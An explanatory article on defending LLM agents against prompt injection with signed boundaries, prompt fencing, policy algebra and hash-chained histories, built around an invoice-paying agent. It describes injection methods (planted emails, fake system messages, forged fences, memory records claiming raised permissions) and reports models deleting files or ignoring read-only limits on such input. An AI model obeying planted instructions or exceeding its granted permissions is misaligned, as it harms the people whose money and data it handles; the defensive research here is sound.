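# Signed Inviolable Boundaries and Injection Attribution in LLM Agents

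## What are signed boundaries and injection attribution for?

Signed boundaries and injection attribution are defences against instructions that attackers plant in text that LLM agents read. An LLM agent is a large language model that calls tools, such as email, file or payment functions, to carry out a task for someone. A signed boundary is a machine-readable limit on the agent's actions, such as a cap on payments. It carries a cryptographic tag that shows who issued it and that nobody has altered it, and software outside the model checks the agent's actions against this limit. Injection attribution traces an instruction, or a value such as an account number, back to the text it came from, which helps to separate planted instructions from the user's own.

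A company might use an agent to pay supplier invoices, under a boundary signed by the finance director. The agent may pay only suppliers on a list, and at most 2,000 euros per payment. Suppose the agent then reads an email asking for payment to a new account. The boundary limits how much the agent can lose, whoever wrote the email, but it can't be used to tell good payments from bad ones below the limit. To do that, someone has to know whose instructions the agent was following.

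### One stream of text

A language model on its own only produces text. A program around it, often called the harness, gives it descriptions of the available tools. When the model writes a tool call (a function's name and arguments), the harness runs the function and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual pattern as a request in ordinary language, followed by a plan that is carried out with tools. The invoice agent might read five emails, look up a supplier, then call a payment function with a payee and an amount.

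By that point the input holds the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions; the user's request; memory, which consists of notes from earlier sessions; and the tool results, here the emails. The harness joins these into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, and tags mark the role each part belongs to. Developers also intend the tags to indicate rank, so that the system prompt outranks the user and the model treats tool results as information rather than commands.

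Role tags are less reliable than they appear. For *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. They used identical web text wrapped in different role tags, so that only the tags distinguished the classes, and then ran the probes on a short conversation with the open model gpt-oss-20b. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning under the correct tags, and still scored 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in user tags. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the probes measured the least role confusion and 70% where they measured the most. Newer models may follow their tags more faithfully, but better training would still not provide the guarantee that security engineers want.

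Prompt injection exploits this weakness. In direct injection, the attacker's instructions arrive in the user's turn. In indirect injection, they sit in content that the agent reads while working, such as an email or a web page, so the attacker needs no access to the agent. Memory can also delay the attack. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes untrusted text that an agent stores in one session and treats as trusted context in a later one.

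In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases that also hides commands in data. Programmers solved SQL injection with parameterised queries, which fix a command's structure before any outside input is added, so the database engine cannot read that input as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation, because it only predicts the next token from all its input. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that if the model cannot keep instructions and data apart, something outside it must. Most of the defences relevant here rest on that conclusion.

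### Confused deputies and reference monitors

The invoice agent is what security engineers call a confused deputy, a component with legitimate permissions that an attacker induces to use them on the attacker's behalf. The email's writer cannot transfer money from the company's bank account, but the agent can, and a payment it makes under an attacker's influence looks to the bank like any other. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises developers to limit the system's actions with deterministic safeguards that contain no language model.

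Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose a strict principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action. The principle is sound but awkward for the invoice agent, whose whole job is to let text from outsiders affect payments. Ignoring every emailed invoice would keep the agent safe but make it useless, so the designer has to let some outside text influence the agent and control what that influence can do.

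The controlling component is a reference monitor, a concept from the 1970s. It sits outside the model and checks every covered action against a policy before the action takes effect. Narisetty and colleagues list the three classical requirements for a monitor: it must always be invoked, be tamper-proof, and be small enough to verify. A second language model that judges whether a payment looks suspicious is hard to verify because of its size. It is also vulnerable to injection, since it reads the same sort of text.

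For the invoice agent the monitor's rule is short. Write *S* for the list of suppliers. A payment goes through only if

payee ∈ *S* and amount ≤ 2,000 euros.

The email's wording doesn't affect this test, even if it influences the model, but the contents of the list do. If *S* records each supplier's account number, the monitor refuses the new account. If *S* records only names, the monitor can allow a payment to a "new account" that an email supplies for a listed supplier.

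### What a signature proves

The monitor must verify that the rule it receives is the one the finance director issued. Three cryptographic tools are relevant to this check.

A hash function turns a document of any length into a short digest, 256 bits for the common SHA-256. Changing one character changes the digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two documents with the same digest. *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) uses this to detect changes to the instructions an operator gives an agent. The user signs a record containing the hash of those instructions, and anyone can check for a later change by computing the hash again. Without a signature, an attacker who can replace the document can also replace the digest stored with it, because computing a hash requires no secret.

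A message authentication code (MAC) relies on a secret key shared by the issuer and the verifier. The issuer computes a tag *t* = MAC(*k*, *m*) from the key *k* and the message *m*, and the verifier recomputes the tag and compares the two. HMAC, the usual kind, computes the tag with a hash function. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) describes an agent whose legitimate memory records each carry an HMAC-SHA256 tag. Software outside the model verifies the tag before a record may enter the context and drops any record that fails. This admission check covers only memory, so it doesn't catch false claims of authority that arrive in a tool result.

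With a MAC, everyone who can verify a tag can also forge one. A digital signature uses two keys instead. The issuer signs with a private key, σ = Sign(*sk*, *m*), and anyone with the matching public key can run Verify(*pk*, *m*, σ), which accepts or rejects the signature. So a bank or an auditor could check the finance director's boundary without being able to issue a new one.

A valid MAC or signature proves origin and integrity, meaning that a holder of the key tagged exactly these bytes. Anyone who steals the key can also produce valid tags. Tags don't expire on their own. A boundary signed last year, with last year's suppliers, still verifies unless the signed text includes start and end dates for its validity, as it does in *Agent Authorization Envelope (AAE)* (Kroehl, 2026).

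A tag also doesn't prove that the content is true or wise, or that the signer had any right to authorise it. In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a system in which one agent lists the requirements in a user's request, ordinary code signs the list, and other agents work from it. When the researchers altered lists in transit, the system never violated a requirement if the lists were signed, and did so 79.2 percentage points more often if they were unsigned. They then planted a single adversarial line that took effect before the signing. The share of runs ending in an unsafe decision rose from 14.6% to 37.5% with one model, from 11.1% to 63.9% with a second and from 16.7% to 97.2% with a third. All of those decisions rested on lists that were already corrupt when the code signed them. The tasks were synthetic and the models small, so the percentages may not carry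 over to other systems, but the mechanism does, because a signature scheme cannot check whether a list matches what the user meant.

### When is a boundary inviolable?

A boundary deserves the word "inviolable" if it meets three conditions.

- Only its issuer can change it. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) puts the same idea as a design principle: an agent is subject to policy and never its author. The agent may draft a rule, but a human has to take the step that makes it binding.
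- No derived instruction can loosen it. Agents break tasks into smaller ones and hand them on, sometimes to other agents, and each new instruction may keep the limit or tighten it. A helper working for the invoice agent could have a cap of 500 euros but never one of 5,000.
- Software outside the model checks it on every action it covers. This is the reference monitor's "always invoked" requirement applied to one document.

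Each deployment needs to be tested to see whether it meets these conditions. A deployment fails if the agent can read the signing key, or if the software that creates sub-tasks copies a limit from model output instead of from the signed original. It also fails if the monitor watches only the payment function while the agent has a web browser that can reach the bank's site.

No published system or standard appears to use the word "inviolable" for signed limits on an agent. Nelson's individual Internet-Draft comes closest. An Internet-Draft of this kind is a working paper that anyone may submit to the body that sets internet standards, and it has no official standing. Nelson's draft defines "boundaries" as prohibitions, signed by the user, that no later instruction from the operator may waive. It also allows a signed list of the sources that may instruct the agent, and a verifier must reject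 any action whose instruction came from another source. The draft therefore combines boundaries with attribution, but the source list works only if something has labelled the instruction's source correctly.

The rest of the idea comes from several lines of work that developed separately. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026) proposes signing prompts and making each derived prompt inherit its parent's prohibitions. Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, defines signed credentials that name the tools an agent may call and the arguments it may use. Kroehl's envelope can hold a maximum transaction value and a list of permitted domains, which is close to the finance director's rule. Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, have owners sign unchangeable "behavioral constitutions" that a service outside the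 agent enforces, but they exclude prompt injection from the design's scope. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, survey the wider field and find it fragmented by attack type, application and benchmark.

### Three questions about one email

Suppose the invoice agent pays the new account. An investigator would want to know where the account number came from, whether the email caused the payment, and whether the email had authority to direct it. Answering the first question is called source attribution, and answering the second is called influence attribution. The second question can be framed as whether the agent would have made the same payment without the email. Tracing can't settle the third, because authority is a source's right to direct a given action, and the company decides which sources have that right.

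The answers differ in ordinary cases. If the user says "pay the invoice in this morning's email", the account number comes from the email, which also shapes the payment, but the user authorized it. If the agent pays a listed supplier early because of an instruction in an email, the account number comes from the company's own records and looks trustworthy, but nobody entitled to request the payment did so. If the user had already supplied the same account number, the email contains a matching number but may not have affected the payment.

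Ye and colleagues give the everyday example of a fund transfer, which is routine when a manager requests it but could be catastrophic when a stranger does. A signature on the email could prove that a real supplier wrote it, but would not give the supplier the right to change the finance director's list.

### Measuring attacks and usefulness

Most published defences in this area report results on AgentDojo, a test environment that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built to measure security and usefulness together. It simulates four settings: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, travel booking and online banking. Each setting has user tasks (legitimate requests) and injection tasks (attackers' goals), and AgentDojo pairs every user task with every injection task in the same setting. In the first version, banking had 16 user tasks and 9 injection tasks, which gave 144 cases,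 and the four settings together had 97 user tasks and 629 cases. Version 1.2.2, which *AutoPI* (2026) uses, has 949 cases.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that the planted text goes where a stranger's words would normally appear, such as the body of an email or the contents of a file. After the agent finishes, a program checks what changed in the simulated accounts and inboxes. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an injection that hijacked the agent might hijack the judge too.

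The benchmark reports two measures. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes, measured both without attacks and under attack. Under attack, a case counts only if the agent also avoids harmful side effects. Neither measure is very informative alone, since an agent that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. For example, one banking task asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a text file. A defence that barred all outside data from payments would block an attacker's account number there, but it would also prevent the agent from paying the bill.

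A low attack success rate also doesn't show why the attacks failed. The model may have ignored the injected instruction, or a monitor may have refused the action, and only the refusal is evidence about a boundary. The rate depends on the attacks too. *AutoDojo* (2026), which optimises its injections, succeeded 52.4% of the time against undefended agents, compared with 23.1% for the best earlier adaptive attack.

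## Can a model be made to obey only signed text?

A developer could try to make the invoice agent's model reject planted orders itself. The finance director's instructions would carry a mark that outsiders can't produce, and the model would ignore any instruction without it. Researchers have tried versions of this since at least January 2024. Ordinary software can easily check the mark, but getting a model to act on the result every time is much harder, and no scheme tried so far guarantees it.

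### Secret words

*Signed-Prompt* (Suo, 2024) worked with a single command, "delete". Before an authorised user's request reaches the assistant, an encoder replaces every expression of deletion with "toeowx", a string that rarely occurs in ordinary language. Emails and other outside text don't pass through the encoder, so a planted order still contains the plain word. Suo adjusted the assistant to translate the rare string into the system's real deletion command and the plain word into an invalid command that ends in an error.

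The encoder was a prompted language model, OpenAI's GPT-4. It had to recognise deletion requests in several languages, in synonyms and in hints, such as a user's remark about not wanting to see a file anymore. It got 96.67% of the hints right and made no mistakes on the rest. Suo built the assistant twice, once by prompting GPT-4 and once by fine-tuning the small open model ChatGLM-6B. No unsigned attack caused a deletion in either version. The GPT-4 version carried out every signed command, and the fine-tuned one carried out between 73% and 100%, depending on the type of request. Suo doesn't say how many commands were tested. The simulated attackers only sent unsigned requests and never tried to obtain the secret string.

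Suo calls the replacement "signing", but the string works more like a password. The rare string stays the same across files and days, so anyone who sees it once can use it to delete any file, whereas a digital signature on "delete the March draft" would fail on "delete the ledger". The model also has to know the string, from its prompt or its training, and might reveal it. Nothing outside the model checks that the request contained the string before the deletion runs.

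*FATH* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) addresses the reuse problem by changing the secret for each query. It uses HMAC to generate five new tags each time. Two separate the user's instruction from outside text in the input, and the other three mark the model's reasoning, its authorised response and its unauthorised response. The model answers every instruction it finds, including planted ones, and puts each answer under a tag. A simple parser then passes on only the text inside the authorised tag. Attack success fell to near zero on GPT-3.5, and to zero on Llama 3 against injections optimised with access to the model's weights.

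An attacker can't prepare these tags in advance because the HMAC is computed over state that changes with each query. The tags therefore work as one-time passwords and don't authenticate the text they enclose. The model still assigns each answer to a tag, and if it labels the attacker's answer as authorised, the parser will pass it on.

### Prompt Fencing

By late 2025 researchers were tying the mark to the text itself. *A2AS* (2025) proposes tags that contain a hash of each prompt's origin, content and metadata, so that software can reject a prompt whose hash doesn't match. Peh (2025), in *Prompt Fencing*, went further and used digital signatures. Peh wraps each segment of the prompt in a "fence", which is a triple

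F = (C, M, σ), with σ = Sign(*sk*, H(C ‖ M)).

C is the content, M is the metadata, H is the hash function SHA-256, and ‖ means joining the two texts end to end. The metadata must include a type (instructions, content or data) and a rating (trusted, partially trusted or untrusted), and can also include the source and the time. For the invoice agent, the system prompt would go into a trusted fence of type "instructions" and each email into an untrusted fence of type "content". Because one signature covers both the content and the metadata, an attacker can't take the "trusted" rating from the system prompt and attach it to an email.

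Fences are written in XML, a text format with labelled tags, which allows the same metadata to be written in many ways. For example, the rating can come before or after the type, with one or more spaces between them. Each version gives a different hash, even though the meaning is the same. Peh therefore defines a canonical form, with the attributes in alphabetical order and no extra whitespace, and both the signer and the verifier convert the metadata to it before hashing.

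A program called the security gateway sits between the application and the model. It parses each fence, rebuilds the canonical metadata, computes the hash and verifies the signature with the public key. If any fence fails, the gateway rejects the whole prompt. This is the safe choice, but it lets an attacker block a prompt by planting a fake fence in it. Peh leaves denial of service out of scope.

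No model had been trained on fences, so Peh put rules at the front of the prompt. Under these rules, the model must never treat text in an untrusted fence as instructions, must follow instructions only from trusted fences, and must identify every section's rating before it answers. The rules don't mention partially trusted text, so the model has to infer how to treat it. They also don't protect the invoice agent from a false account number in an email, because the number is data the agent is supposed to read.

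Peh tested the scheme by having Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 score restaurant reviews from 1 to 5. Half of the reviews contained a false end marker and a fake system message requesting a score of 100. Each model went through 100 reviews three times with fences and three times without, which gave 300 injection attempts per condition across the two models. Without fences, 260 attempts succeeded (119 of 150 on Gemini and 141 of 150 on Claude), compared with none when fences and rules were used. Signing and checking added about 2 milliseconds per request.

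Peh tried the second type of attack, forgery, once. The planted text closed the untrusted fence and opened a "trusted" one with an invented signature, and the gateway rejected the prompt before it reached the model. One trial is enough because the result follows from the algorithm. As long as the private key stays secret and the gateway's code is correct, nobody has a practical way to forge a valid signature.

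None of the 300 attempts involved a forged fence, so they didn't test the signatures. The gateway correctly passed every prompt, including those with poisoned reviews, and the models then ignored the planted notes because of the labels and rules. Peh didn't test the same labels and rules without signatures, but the results would probably have been much the same, since the model can't verify a signature and the gateway may even remove it. The fall from 260 to 0 therefore measures how well two models obeyed correct labels against one style of attack that hadn't been adapted to the rules. Peh concedes that current models may still follow instructions in untrusted text, and hopes that developers will train future models on fences.

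### Does a model obey a true label?

Ye and colleagues used probes that read a model's internal activations for signs of who is speaking. They placed user messages from 200 real conversations inside genuine tool tags, where a planted command would sit. Across four open models, the probes gave the text a 76% to 88% probability of being the user's and never more than a 20% probability of being tool output. The tags were already correct, so signing them would not have changed the result. However, these models had no fencing rules in their prompts, and they may be weaker than the two that Peh used.

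The most detailed experiments on the question come from the October 2026 revision of Jun Wen Leong's *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, which withdraws several claims of the first version. The agent in these tests manages files and has a tool that deletes all of them. Leong plants a memory record containing a request to use the tool and counts a failure only when the model emits an actual tool call. When the system prompt didn't forbid deletion, whether GPT-5.5 failed depended almost entirely on tone.

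| Style of the planted record | Trials | Deletion calls |
|---|---|---|
| Loud authority markers | 119 | 0% |
| The same without its header | 104 | 0% |
| Calm request, no claim of authority | 150 | 84.0% |
| Polite institutional notice | 150 | 80.7% |
| Wording that presupposes approval | 150 | 98.7% |
| Claim that others already agree | 150 | 100% |

The calm request claimed no authority and still worked, so fake credentials don't explain why the model complied. It seems to have refused only text that looked like an attack. Ye and colleagues call this attack memorisation, as opposed to recognising where text comes from. Leong fairly notes that where nothing prohibits deletion, carrying out a polite request isn't in itself a breach of policy. The results still show that the model would act on memory content that nobody had verified.

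Other models did better. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview made no deletion calls under any of the rewordings. Among the Anthropic models, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 did, deleting in 69.3% of trials when the order appeared as one item in a dull task list. Leong also had a language model rewrite the attack over 20 generations against Claude Sonnet 5, and none of the 900 queries succeeded. A similar search against the best prompt defence for GPT-4.1 mini took no more than 50 queries to find a wording that worked every time. The model rewriting the attack on Sonnet 5 was GPT-4.1 mini, which is far weaker than what a real attacker could use in late 2026.

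A score of zero can also mean that the model hardly uses the tool. Leong separately tested models with authorised deletion requests. Gemini 3 Flash Preview carried out 0 of 50 with one message arrangement and 26 of 50 with another. If a model won't delete files even for its owner, its refusal to delete them for an attacker doesn't show whether it can tell the two apart. Leong didn't run this test on Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so its zero is hard to interpret.

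Prompt Fencing relies on rules in the prompt, and small changes to such rules can greatly change a model's behaviour. Leong asked ten models to inspect their context for forged claims before acting, using two versions of the instruction. GPT-4.1 mini deleted the files in 6 of 150 trials with the first version and in all 150 with the second, which was longer and ended by telling the model to go on and respond to the user's request. Prompt defences can work well on a particular model, as when one verification procedure cut GPT-4.1 mini's rate from 100% to 1%. But a developer would have to test each defence on each model, and again after every update.

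Another of Leong's tests resembles the finance director's problem. The system prompt gave the agent read-only access, the user asked for a deletion anyway, and a memory record contained the claim that the agent's permissions had been temporarily raised. GPT-4.1 mini attempted the deletion in 50 of 50 trials, GPT-5.1 in 3 and GPT-5.5 in none. No model attempted it without the record, so adding the claim was enough to make GPT-4.1 mini disregard a limit written only in the prompt.

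### Can training guarantee the separation?

All of these failures might be faults that better training will fix. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, argue that training alone can never provide a guarantee. They start by defining what it would mean to separate commands from data. A system needs a function that sorts every input into one or the other, and the function must meet three conditions:

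- *Unforgeability.* The sorting depends on an authenticated channel or a fixed property of the representation, and never on what the text looks like.
- *Verifiability before execution.* Software can check the sorting before anything runs, and an attacker's input can't alter it.
- *Non-bypass.* No input that counts as data can trigger an operation reserved for commands.

Their theorem covers systems in which trusted and untrusted text reach the model as one stream of tokens, and which tell the two apart only by content and the model's own computation. In any such system, they claim, an attacker could write some text that the model would treat as a trusted instruction with non-zero probability. Their proof sketch argues that the attacker writes in the same medium that the classifier reads, and so can imitate trusted text or search for odd strings until one crosses the model's learned boundary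 between untrusted and trusted text.

The sketched theorem needs the extra premise that the model obeys somebody, because a model that treats all text as data has no boundary between instructions and data for an attacker to cross. With that premise, the core of the argument is that if a model follows a sentence because of what it contains, an attacker can write the same sentence.

Bhattarai and Vu treat role tags as tokens that an attacker can include in planted text, but a careful harness can prevent this by reserving certain tokens for the tags and never producing them from outside text. The model's input then contains a mark that the attacker can't forge. This also weakens their argument that alignment research won't solve the problem. They argue that even a perfectly aligned model can't verify where text came from because its input lacks that information, but a harness that labels text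 accurately supplies it. It remains uncertain whether a model will follow the labels on every input, and the measurements by Ye and colleagues suggest that some models don't.

"Non-zero probability" is also a weaker claim than it sounds. A language model usually picks each token at random from a distribution that gives every token some chance, however small, so a forbidden tool call has a non-zero probability even without an attack. Forging a signature or MAC also has a non-zero probability, since a forger could guess a 256-bit MAC tag with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶.

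Cryptographers can bound the chance that a forged message will pass a MAC check, whatever the forger writes. The bound depends on an assumption about the algorithm that many people have tried to break, and it is small enough to ignore. For a trained model, developers have only failure rates on the attacks that somebody thought to try. Put this way, the argument seems sound, and it agrees with what Bhattarai and Vu say they mean. They accept that training can lower attack rates, and deny only that it can give a deterministic guarantee against inputs that an attacker chooses.

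Prompt Fencing falls outside the theorem because a trusted gateway verifies its labels. It meets the first two conditions of the definition but fails the third, since nothing stops the model from acting on text in a fence marked "untrusted". Signing the model's input is therefore insufficient, and something also has to check its output. Bhattarai and Vu use a reference monitor for this and let the model propose actions only from a fixed list. Leong reached a similar conclusion after trying an external monitor in a sandbox. The guarantee covers only actions that the policy forbids, so a user who is allowed to send email can still send a harmful one.

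### How low can the failure rate go?

Training has greatly reduced the rates. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on injections written by GPT-Red, a model it built to find such attacks. According to The Hacker News (2026), the GPT-5.6 version called Sol failed one-sixth as often on a benchmark of direct injections as GPT-5.5, which was four months older. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's August 2026 figures, in which Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks. Sol's failure rate averaged 3.77% on indirect attacks, the kind the invoice agent faces, and two sister models did slightly better at 3.32% and 2.94%. Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan.

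A good result in one setting may not carry over to another. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 injection attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

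Persistence helps the attacker, though less than simple arithmetic predicts. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives a success rate of 4.7% for one strong attack on that older model. From this, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred, but Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63%. The attempts evidently weren't independent. In some cases every attempt failed, but in well over half at least one succeeded.

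If no attack succeeds in *n* independent trials, the model's true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, or 1% for Peh's 300 attempts. Even this bound is optimistic, because it assumes that future attacks will resemble the ones in the test. Leong's 119 trials with loud authority markers put GPT-5.5's failure rate between 0% and 3.1%. When the wording changed, the rate rose above 80%. The interval was correct only for that style of attack, and an attacker can choose another. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI similarly notes that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings.

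The rate also depends on what counts as a failure. Leong ran 50 differently worded attacks on 29 models and scored the same 14,294 trials in three ways. The average failure rate was 1.21% under the rule set in advance, which counted only deletion calls that named the protected folder. It was 12.9% when calls to delete the parent folder also counted, and 20.2% when any deletion call counted. On most real file systems, deleting the parent folder would also destroy the protected one.

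Whether a low failure rate is good enough depends on how much damage each failure can do. Suppose the invoice agent receives 200 hostile emails and fails on 3.77% of them, a rate from OpenAI's tests that may not match any real deployment. It would attempt seven or eight wrong payments. Each could be for any amount in the account if the model is the only defence, but would lose at most 2,000 euros if the finance director's cap is enforced outside the model.

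## How is a boundary declared so that no later instruction can loosen it?

Later instructions can't loosen a boundary if software outside the model combines each new request with the existing limits and keeps only what both allow. The model's output may still include requests for more permissions, but the software won't grant them. *Protecting Context and Prompts*, published in February 2026, formalizes this as a small algebra of policies and proves that derived instructions never gain permissions. The proofs are short and sound. The harder problems are in their assumptions, above all that somebody has written the right policy.

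### What the boundary contains

For the invoice agent, the finance director's declaration might contain:

- *Allowed resources:* the invoice mailbox, for reading, and payments to accounts on the supplier list.
- *Denied resources:* edits to the supplier list, and any file whose name contains "credential". A denial overrides a permission where the two overlap.
- *Constraints:* at most 2,000 euros per payment.
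- *Issuer:* the finance director, identified by a public key.
- *Validity period:* 1 January to 31 December 2026.
- *Signature:* the director's digital signature over all of the above.

*Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026), a companion paper by the same authors, defines MAPL, a policy language for declaring such boundaries. A MAPL policy has an identifier, lists of allowed and denied resources, constraints, and, optionally, an expiry time. Resource names may include wildcards, so one line can cover a whole folder. An "extends" field names a parent policy, which lets a department add restrictions to the company's policy without copying it.

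The MAPL grammar has no field for an issuer or a signature. Instead, a protected store holds the policies, and each signed tool call specifies the policy that applies to it. This works inside one company, where every monitor can query the store. A bank without access to the store would need the director's signature on the policy itself.

### Combining two policies

*Protecting Context and Prompts* writes a policy as P = (A, D, C), where A is the set of allowed resources, D is the set of denied resources and C is the constraints. The policy permits an operation if its resource is in A and not in D, and the operation satisfies C. Write π(P) for the set of operations that P permits. Two policies combine as follows:

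P₁ ∩ P₂ = (A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∪ D₂, tightest(C₁, C₂)).

The symbol ∩ means the members two sets share, and ∪ means the members of either. A resource is therefore allowed only if both policies permit it and neither denies it. For constraints, Rajagopalan and Rao take the smaller of two numeric limits and keep every precondition from either policy.

Suppose the user asks the agent to pay this month's invoices, and the agent derives a narrower instruction to pay one supplier. The derived instruction may request a policy of its own, but it receives

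P_child = P_parent ∩ P_requested.

The main theorem, called monotonic restriction, is that the child can do nothing its parent couldn't. To prove it, take any operation that the child's policy permits. Its resource is in both allowed sets, so it is in the parent's. It is in neither denied set, so the parent doesn't deny it. The operation satisfies the tightest constraints, so it satisfies the parent's too. The parent therefore permits the same operation. Repeating the argument at each step gives

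π(Pₙ) ⊆ … ⊆ π(P₁) ⊆ π(P₀),

where ⊆ means "is contained in".

A second theorem, transitive denial, is that nothing further down the chain can undo a denial. Each child's denied set is its parent's plus whatever the request adds, so every descendant's set contains everything its ancestors denied.

Neither proof involves the language model, so an attacker can't defeat them with clever wording. But both depend on the implementation correctly identifying the tightest value for each rule. For a spending cap, the smaller number is stricter, but for a rule such as "at least two approvers", the larger number is. Software that always took the minimum would loosen the approver rule while appearing to combine the policies correctly.

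Missing policies are another weak point, because an absent policy adds no constraints in MAPL. If an administrator deletes the organisation's policy by mistake, the monitor enforces only the remaining policies. A cautious deployment would make certain policies mandatory and refuse every payment if any of them is missing.

### The invoice agent's limits

Three policies apply when the invoice agent makes a payment: the task's, the payment tool's and the organisation's. Suppose they read as follows, and the bank has frozen supplier C's account.

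| Policy | Allowed payees | Denied payees | Cap per payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | A, B, C | none | 5,000 euros |
| Payment tool | A, B, C, D | C | 10,000 euros |
| Organisation | B, C, D | none | 2,000 euros |
| Combined | B, C | C | 2,000 euros |

The agent can pay only supplier B, and at most 2,000 euros at a time. Suppose a planted email leads the model to derive an instruction with a cap of 50,000 euros and an extra payee, X. The new cap is min(2,000, 50,000) = 2,000 euros. The intersection of the two payee lists excludes X because X isn't on the original list. If the model still attempts a payment of 50,000 euros, the monitor refuses it.

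A request for a lower cap does take effect, and nothing further down the chain can then get back to 2,000.

The same rule blocks a genuine invoice for 6,000 euros. MAPL deliberately has no override, because the theorems wouldn't hold with one. Administrators can create temporary groups with an expiry time, but these groups' policies also combine by intersection, so they can't lift the organisation's cap. To allow the payment, the director has to issue a new boundary. An inviolable limit should work this way, though it may tempt a busy director to set a generous cap at the start.

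The MAPL paper also says that inheritance greatly reduces the number of rules needed. With M users and N resources, it counts about log M + N policies instead of M × N separate rules. The log M term seems too low. In a company of 4,096 people arranged in groups of eight, each person sits under four levels of groups, and four is the base-8 logarithm of 4,096. But those levels contain 512 + 64 + 8 + 1 = 585 groups, any of which might need its own policy. Inheritance still saves a lot of work, since 585 policies are far fewer than one rule for each pairing of person and resource.

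### Signed lineage

The algebra is useful only if the software applies it to the real parent policy. *Protecting Context and Prompts* therefore turns each instruction into a signed record, which it calls an authenticated prompt:

P = (text, id, parent, policy, σ).

The signature σ covers all the other fields. When a user starts a task, the software creates a root prompt whose policy combines the user's permissions, the organisation's rules and any limits the user adds. Each derived prompt carries the identifier, text and signature of both its immediate parent and the root. The parent's details let a verifier check the prompt's link to its parent, and the root's text preserves the user's original request. A prompt's record stays about the same size however long the chain grows. The software counts the steps from the root and rejects prompts beyond a fixed depth.

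The monitor at each tool, called a policy enforcement point, handles a call in this order:

1. It looks up the caller's public key and verifies the signature on the call.
2. It combines the policy that came with the call with the tool's policy and the organisation's policy, which it fetches itself.
3. It refuses the call if the resource is in the combined denied set or missing from the allowed set.
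4. Otherwise it runs the tool and signs the result.

This published procedure doesn't compare the policy in the call with the parent's policy. The software that derives the prompt narrows the parent's policy, then signs the result with the agent's key. An attacker who obtained that key could leave out the task's 5,000-euro cap. The organisation's 2,000-euro cap would survive, because the monitor gets it from its own store, but a limit that existed only in the task, such as "pay nobody but supplier B today", could disappear. A simple fix is for the monitor to also fetch the parent's policy and check that the child's fits inside it.

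A valid signature doesn't show that the user wanted the instruction. If an email tricks the model into deriving "pay supplier B 1,900 euros today", the signatures and the lineage still verify. Rajagopalan and Rao acknowledge this with an example in which a poisoned document leads the model to request a credentials file. The call has a valid signature, and only the policy's denial stops it.

### A history that shows tampering

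An agent also acts on what has happened so far, including earlier messages and tool results. An attacker who could edit this history might add a false approval to it. *Protecting Context and Prompts* guards against this with a hash chain. After each tool call, the software computes

Hₙ₊₁ = SHA-256(Hₙ ‖ σ_call ‖ result),

which joins the previous hash, the signature on the call and the result, then hashes them together. Each hash depends on everything before it. If someone later changes the third result, the recorded fourth hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it.

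Each history belongs to one named user or agent, and the software rejects updates from anybody else. Each call also includes a sequence number that must match the current state, so an attacker can't capture a signed payment request and reuse it later.

A hash chain can miss deletions at the end because the remaining records still form a valid chain. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, deleted one record at random from an audit log in each of 2,000 trials. The chain alone revealed 88.2% of the deletions. Adding a regular signed statement of the latest hash raised this to 100%.

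Even a complete chain doesn't protect the agent from a malicious document that it fetches in the normal way. When the invoice agent opens an attacker's email, the call is legitimate, the mail tool signs the result, and the software adds the email's text to the chain. Verification then correctly shows that nobody has changed the email, including its planted instruction, since it arrived.

Attestations make better use of the signed history. An attestation is a signed proof that an operation finished, and a MAPL policy can require one before it permits the next step. In one of the paper's examples, the agent can't write a report until an analysis has finished, and can't email the report until it is written. The finance director could require every payment to have an attestation from a program that matches invoices to purchase orders. A planted email then couldn't get the agent to skip the matching.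 But if the program accepts bad matches, it will produce valid attestations for them.

### How strong is the evidence?

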